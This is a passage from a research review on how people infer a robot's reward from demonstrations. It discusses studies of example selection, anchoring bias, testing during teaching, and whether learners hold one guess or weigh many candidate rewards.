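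It is less clear that good diagnosis caused the benefit. AToM identified people's misconceptions correctly 71 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 53 percent, barely better than chance, yet they taught about equally well. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which Ross and Andreas think may be easier to learn from. The experiment also didn't include a carefully chosen fixed sequence. We can't tell from this study or the rectangle experiment how much people gain when a good teacher also sees their guesses.

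### When a first impression persists

People may hold on to a wrong guess even after the teacher has identified it. Bauer et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users' Information Processing*, report that people show confirmation bias when they revise their understanding of an AI system, so misconceptions can persist and accumulate. For example, someone convinced that the robot's reward penalizes mud might see it cross a muddy patch and conclude that its camera was dirty.

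In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied 110 students' first impressions of a program that searched cooking videos for actions, such as someone washing a carrot. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. The program was good at finding what some rules required and bad at finding what others did. All the students checked the same rules, but some started with those the program handled well and others with those it handled badly.

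Students who saw the program's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to the students trusting the program too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognized the things it was good at. Explaining the program's results did not remove these effects.

The students also predicted whether the program would match particular video frames to a search. They were right about 60 percent of the time with or without explanations, but those who had seen explanations were more confident. A teacher who only asked people whether they understood the program would have missed that the explanations had not improved their predictions, so a robot's teacher should ask viewers what the robot will do and treat their confidence as a separate matter.

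First impressions had much less influence in a more recent experiment. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) asked 713 people to correct a fictitious program that marked faces in blurred photographs with boxes. In the first study, the program's accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent for one group, fell from 80 to 40 percent for another and stayed at 60 percent for a third. The order had only small effects. When the program misplaced its box on a difficult photograph, people's boxes overlapped with it by an average of 19 percent in the group whose program had started badly and 24 percent in the other two. The three groups reported similar trust in the program.

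In the second study, people worked with a program that was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, then heard that it was being updated. Everyone then saw the same photographs and boxes, with 60 percent of the boxes correct, and the groups agreed with the program about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. But every participant heard about the update, so we don't know whether people would have adjusted just as well without hearing about it.

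Both sets of experiments concern how reliable a program seems, not what a robot is optimizing for. In the second set, people could look for the face themselves, so they had less need to rely on their first impression. Someone watching a robot can't see its reward, and an early wrong guess may affect how they interpret everything that follows.

The teacher can prepare for this by controlling the first few examples, as Nourani and colleagues recommend for systems where mistakes have serious consequences. If most newcomers conclude from the short detour that the robot always avoids mud, the teacher should show the long detour immediately afterward. The crossing should also be hard to explain away, which is another reason to use a six-step detour and show the dry route that the robot rejected. Asking viewers for a prediction first may also help, since someone who has just said "around" can't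 easily claim to have expected the crossing, but none of these studies tested this.

If the robot's reward has changed, the teacher should tell viewers so that they know which examples still apply. The teacher should not falsely announce a change to make viewers reconsider, because they might also discard the correct evidence they had seen.

### When the question changes the answer

A person may change their answer because someone asked again, as the preschoolers in the experiment with changing questioners seem to have done. The teacher could mistake the new answer for a new guess about the robot and start correcting an error the person never made.

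The teacher can ask about a new place each time, changing the scenery but keeping the same difference in route length, so that viewers are less likely to think the teacher is rejecting their last answer. The teacher should explain at the start that everyone gets several questions whether or not their answers are right, and should avoid asking "Are you sure?" If an answer is surprising, the teacher can check whether it was a slip by asking about a second situation that distinguishes between the same guesses.

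A question can also make a viewer abandon a correct guess. Suppose it prompts one in five of the viewers who hold Balanced, the true reward, to draw a new guess, and they remember only the short detour. Six in ten of those who redraw will choose Mud-averse, so 12 percent of the viewers who were right will now be wrong. If both detours stay on the screen and viewers check them, anyone who reconsiders will find Balanced again.

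The choice of questions can also give viewers a hint. Someone who has never thought about mud may start to consider it when every question includes a muddy path. That may be welcome during teaching, but it makes the test a poor measure of what the examples alone taught. Mixing in a few questions about other features would make the hint less obvious.

To measure these effects, the teacher could show all viewers the same examples, but question half of them after every example and the other half only at the end. If the two halves' final predictions differ, the cause must be the earlier questions or chance.

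## What have studies of people learning a robot's reward shown?

Only a few experiments have shown people a robot's behavior and then measured what they learned about its reward. The results suggest that some sets of examples teach people better than others, and that testing people during the teaching can help them learn. The evidence on whether people hold one guess at a time is indirect, because the researchers weren't studying that question.

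### One example or several?

Huang and colleagues taught people the driving style of a simulated car. Its reward penalized getting close to the other car on the road, changing speed, turning and missing its goal, with weights that made it fairly bold in traffic. Three kinds of situation were informative, each with two possible maneuvers. The car could merge ahead of another vehicle or behind it, follow a slower vehicle or pass it, and speed up or move out of the way when a vehicle followed it too closely.

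The teaching program chose examples to suit a model of the learner. An exact learner needed only one example, because in the situation the program picked, every wrong reward would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the team also tried five approximate learners that overlook them. The most successful one rules out a reward only if its path would be visibly far from the path shown. All six are full-posterior learners, meaning they consider every candidate reward.

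The main study kept 161 people after an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen for one learner model, then took six tests, one for each maneuver. In each test, they picked which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, made negative if they picked the wrong path.

People taught with the best approximate model scored higher than those taught with the exact model (p = .025). But the researchers chose that model after seeing the results for all five, and correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about .125. People taught with the other approximate models scored little better than the exact group. The exact group saw one example and others saw up to eight, but the number of examples didn't predict people's scores (r = .03).

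### Seeing one maneuver but not its opposite

Extra examples may have failed to help because an example of one maneuver can make people worse at predicting the other. People usually did well on a maneuver they had seen. But people who had seen the car merge ahead and never behind did worse on the merging-behind test than people who had seen neither.

Huang's team turned this pattern into a count of helpful examples. The count is the number of times a person saw the tested maneuver or, if they saw only the opposite maneuver, minus the number of times they saw that. Someone who saw three merges ahead and none behind gets +3 for the merging-ahead test and −3 for the merging-behind test. This count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = .83).

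The correlation describes the same data that suggested the count, so it can't confirm the pattern independently. It also seems to rest on group averages, since the reported p-value fits 42 data points, which is six tests for each of seven groups. (The seventh was a later group that saw randomly chosen situations.)

A follow-up experiment tested the idea on 53 new people. For one group, the program chose examples for the best approximate learner, then added examples of any missing maneuvers. For the other group, it picked one random example of each maneuver, including two from situations where the other car didn't matter. The table compares three teaching methods with showing people eight random situations.

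| Examples | Difference from random situations |
|---|---|
| Chosen for the best approximate learner | p = .23 |
| One random example of each maneuver | p = .159 |
| Chosen for the best approximate learner, with missing maneuvers added | p = .049 |

Only the last method did significantly better, and it barely reached significance even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also recruited these groups at different times rather than randomly assigning people across all of them. The paper reports F = 1.82 and p = .07 for its overall test of coverage, but that F value gives a p-value of about .18. A t value of 1.82 would give .07, so the paper may have mislabeled the statistic. The harm from one-sided examples is plausible, but the evidence that adding the missing maneuvers fixes it is weak.

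### Does this mean people held one guess?

A person who holds one guess at a time could easily make this mistake. If they see the car merge ahead and guess that it never gives way, further merges ahead will fit that guess, so they have no reason to reconsider it before the test.

However, the mud robot example shows why learners don't have to hold one guess at a time to make this mistake. The table gives the share of one-guess viewers who correctly predict each detour under the strict likelihood. A full-posterior learner assigns each correct prediction a probability equal to that share.

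| Examples seen | Correct about a two-step detour | Correct about a four-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 70% |
| short detour only | 100% | 40% |
| long detour only | 29% | 100% |
| both | 100% | 100% |

Seeing either example alone makes people worse at predicting the opposite behavior than seeing no example, as in the driving study. A full-posterior learner shows this pattern because the example rules out a wrong reward that happened to predict the robot's behavior correctly in the other situation.

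Confidence could help distinguish the two kinds of learner. After the short detour, one-guess viewers would each be sure of their prediction for four steps, while full-posterior learners would be only moderately confident. Huang's participants rated how well each of the four paths matched the car's style, so their ratings might show whether they thought a second path was also plausible. But the published score uses only the rating of the path they picked.

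Another possible explanation is that people simply remember that the car merged ahead and expect it to do so again, without thinking about its reward. This fits the finding that people did well on the maneuvers they had seen. If people do this, an example of merging would not help them predict how the car behaves when another vehicle follows too closely, whereas a guess about the reward would apply to both situations.

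Huang and colleagues also suggest that people may first decide which maneuver the car will make and then choose a path that fits it. If so, they would need to see each maneuver at least once before they could consider it. Or people may base their guesses on features of the situation that the car's reward doesn't include.

People might also assume that the examples are representative of what the robot does. Suppose viewers of the mud robot think a teacher would show a crossing half the time if the robot sometimes crossed mud. Seeing it go around is then half as likely under Balanced as under Mud-averse, so the probability of Balanced after the short detour is 0.25 instead of 0.40. A second short detour lowers it to 0.14, but changes nothing for one-guess viewers using the strict likelihood. The driving study's count of helpful examples treats each additional one-sided example as more harmful,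 but the correlation could be high just because people did well on maneuvers they had seen and badly on the others.

The driving study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Each group saw its examples in the order the program had chosen them, and the researchers didn't vary that order or ask people between examples what they believed.

### When do people copy instead of inferring a reward?

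Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared learners that infer rewards with learners that copy actions from similar situations. They first simulated both kinds in several tasks. The learner that inferred rewards did better in a grid world where squares carried different rewards, while the learner that copied actions did better at predicting treatment in a simulation of HIV. In most cases, each learner did best with examples chosen for its way of learning.

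Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to study examples from one of these two tasks and predict what the program would do in new situations. In each task, half of the examples suited copiers and half suited people who infer rewards, and each person saw only one kind. They conclude that people use different methods in different contexts, and that matching the examples to the method can improve people's predictions.

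The researchers had expected people to find reward inference harder in the medical task, because each treatment's effects are harder to work out. A similar difficulty might explain why people seemed to copy the car's maneuvers. Choosing the best path past a moving vehicle requires more calculation than counting the steps around a patch of mud, so results from the mud robot may overstate how well people infer rewards.

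### Choosing examples by what people expect

Lee and colleagues chose examples by comparing the robot's route with the routes a person was likely to expect. Their program kept track of which rewards fit the examples shown so far. It sampled several of these rewards, worked out the route each would lead a person to expect in every available situation, and chose the situation where the robot's actual route would rule out the most rewards.

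An older method compared the robot's route with alternatives that changed one action and then continued as well as possible. Few people would expect such routes. In one, the robot avoids the mud on the way out but drives through it on the way back, which no reward of the kind the robot uses would produce.

The researchers tested both methods on 216 people, who learned about robots in three tasks and then drew the route each robot would take in 18 new situations. Some groups saw examples that introduced features gradually, such as mud and distance before battery charging. The table shows the share of routes people got exactly right, excluding four people with unusually poor results.

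| Examples compared with | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | no | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| One-action changes | yes | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Routes a person might expect | no | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Routes a person might expect | yes | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Averaged over both ways of introducing features, the newer method raised scores on hard tests from 0.37 to 0.44 (p = .048) but lowered them on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 (p = .002). Overall, the two methods did about equally well, but people reported more mental effort with the newer one.

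The whole loss on easy tests came from the group that had to deal with every feature at once. In two of the tasks, the researchers also chose somewhat less informative examples for that group, so that everyone would see the same number of examples. Either difference could have caused the loss, but the result is consistent with the idea that it helps to teach the parts of a reward before combining them.

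The researchers calculated that all four sets of examples ultimately narrowed the possible rewards by the same amount. An ideal full-posterior learner should therefore have learned as much from each set, yet people's scores on easy tests ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. Forgetting explains only part of this, because people could rewatch the examples before the tests. This is some of the best evidence that the theoretical information in a set of robot examples doesn't determine what people learn from it. But it doesn't identify the cause, because people can misread an example or fail to combine it with the others whether they hold one guess or many.

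In the study, a test was hard if few of the rewards a person might still believe in predicted the robot's route. If each person draws one guess from those rewards, the share of people who answer correctly should equal the share of rewards that predict the right route, apart from mistakes in planning. The researchers didn't test whether the two shares were equal, but people did get fewer answers right as the tests got harder, with 86 percent correct on easy tests, 71 percent on medium ones and 40 percent on hard ones.

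People were also less confident on the hard tests. We would expect this if they considered several rewards and noticed that these predicted different routes, which someone with a single guess could not do. But hard tests may also involve routes with nearly equal rewards, which would make even a person with one guess unsure which is better.

### Testing people and reteaching what they missed

Lee's team later suspected that the 2022 lessons had moved too quickly past the early ideas. The study in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* therefore added tests during teaching. It recruited 206 people and analyzed data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only examples. A second also took a test after each lesson, and people who got it wrong saw the correct route next to their own. In the third group, people who failed a test also saw another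 example aimed at their mistake, then took more tests until they got one right.

All participants learned about two robots, then drew the route each robot would take in six new situations. The researchers measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a drawn route would earn than the robot's best route. If the mud robot would cross the mud, drawing a four-step detour instead gives a regret of 1, and drawing a nine-step detour gives a regret of 6.

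| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| The same, with further examples and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

Regret was 43 percent lower in the third group than in the first (p = .027). The second group didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers scaled the delivery robot's weights so that each extra step lowers the reward by about 0.21. If they used the same scale for regret, the difference between the first and third groups equals slightly less than one extra step per test.

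Most of the benefit came with the harder robot, which could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for later steps. To predict whether it would pick up the skateboard, people had to weigh the distance to it against the distance left to travel. Average regret for this robot fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The overall averages imply a much smaller fall for the delivery robot, from about 0.22 to 0.15.

The researchers gave all three groups the same median number of examples and tests combined, so the third group didn't do better merely because its typical member had a longer lesson. But people in that group who made repeated mistakes could receive more tests than others, and, unlike the first group, everyone in it had practiced drawing routes before the final tests. No group received extra examples chosen without a model of the person's beliefs, so we can't tell how much that model contributed.

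The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robots, so these ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. For the skateboard robot, people who received tests and correct answers but no further examples rated the teaching less usable than people who saw only examples did. Many said they wanted more examples to clear up their confusion. Showing people that their guess is wrong may frustrate them if they can't find a better one.

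### Whose particles are they?

The closed-loop program uses a particle filter to track what a person might believe. This doesn't imply that the person thinks with particles, because the robot can track a hundred possible beliefs for someone who holds only one.

Each example divides the program's particles, which are candidate rewards, into those that would produce the robot's route and those that wouldn't. The program gives equal weight to all the consistent particles and less weight to the others the further they are from the boundary between the two groups. When a person answers a test incorrectly, the program compares their route with the correct one and updates the particles again. If an answer conflicts strongly with all the program's predictions, the program can start over with a new set of particles.

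Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023), in *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, used an earlier version of this approach to predict which alternative routes a person would have in mind. In the later version, redrawing the particles lets the program approximate the possible human beliefs more efficiently. The number of particles is a computing choice, and adding more should improve the approximation. In a theory of how people think, that number would instead be a claim about the mind, and changing it would change the theory's predictions about which guesses people lose and how much the order of examples affects them.

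The particles can stand for the single guesses a person might hold or for the range of rewards the person is considering. The choice makes no difference for a fixed series of examples, but it does once the viewer answers a question. Suppose a viewer who has seen the short detour predicts that the robot will go around the mud when the detour is four steps. If they hold one guess and always answer according to it, the robot can be certain that the guess is Mud-averse. If they weigh both Balanced and Mud-averse and answer from the more probable one, they would always give that answer, so the robot learns nothing new and the viewer still gives Balanced a probability of 0.4.

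To model a person who reasons with a few particles, or guesses, the robot would need to assign a probability to each set of guesses the person might hold and predict how the person would redraw them after each example. With three rewards and three guesses, there are ten possible sets, such as two copies of Shortest and one of Balanced.

If the robot's filter no longer includes a belief that the viewer holds, the program may choose the wrong lesson. More particles could prevent this, but they won't bring the true reward back to mind for a viewer who has stopped considering it. That viewer needs an example or a hint that does.

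### Which learner do recent studies assume?

Recent work still mostly assumes that learners keep track of many possible rewards. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* presents a method that chooses each example to suit the learner's current beliefs about the reward, but it models the learner as fully Bayesian. The examples worked well in simulations, but the researchers had not yet tested them on people.

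Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, similarly assume that a person listening to a robot describe its plan considers every possible goal at once. In their simulations, the listener starts with equal probabilities for four goals, and the robot mentions the actions that should reveal the most about its plan. They report that listeners understand the goal much sooner this way than when the robot describes its plan from start to finish or in reverse. The simulated robot tended to begin with actions that directly achieve its goal. The simulations tested the order of information, but not for listeners who hold one guess at a time.

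Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) started from what people say about robots. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, they interviewed nine people who had watched robots learn, then ran a larger study with 34. People made inferences about the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. These robots were still learning, so their mistakes didn't always show what they were trying to do. A viewer of the mud robot could also wrongly infer that it drove through the mud because it didn't know about the dry route, and so keep believing that it always avoids mud.

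Narayan tested a different way of correcting wrong guesses. People in one group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and drew the correct route. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in the closed-loop study's data. On some tests, most people who were wrong had drawn the same route, while on others they had drawn different routes that followed from the same belief, such as that mud lowers the reward less than two steps do. A teacher could therefore prepare for a few common misconceptions instead of every possible one.

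The study had only 39 participants in three groups and found no significant benefit from seeing wrong routes or from explaining one's own predictions. Both of those groups improved slightly on a second set of tests one to one and a half days later, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. These differences could easily be due to chance, especially since nine people didn't return.

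Two observations from the study resemble one-guess learning. One participant described a prediction as "testing my theory of green's value" (green marked where the robot could recharge). In pilot sessions, people often rated tests as more informative when the result confirmed what they already believed. Both observations suggest that people favored one explanation, but not that they had forgotten the alternatives or never considered them.

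The closest work in robotics to fitting a one-guess model is about people learning to control a robot. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, assume that a person acts on a single current estimate, such as how heavily a robot arm will respond. Their program infers from the person's actions where that estimate began and how each new experience changed it. A robot arm that used this method helped people learn to control it. But the estimate changes by a fixed rule, so two people with the same starting estimate and experiences would always reach the same estimate, whereas in win-stay, lose-sample they could draw different guesses.

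None of these studies fits a model with randomly drawn guesses, such as win-stay, lose-sample, to people's successive answers about a robot's reward. Bramley and colleagues fit such models to individual people's judgments about causal diagrams, so the method exists. Suitable data may exist too, because the participants' responses from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* are public, including routes that many of them drew between lessons.
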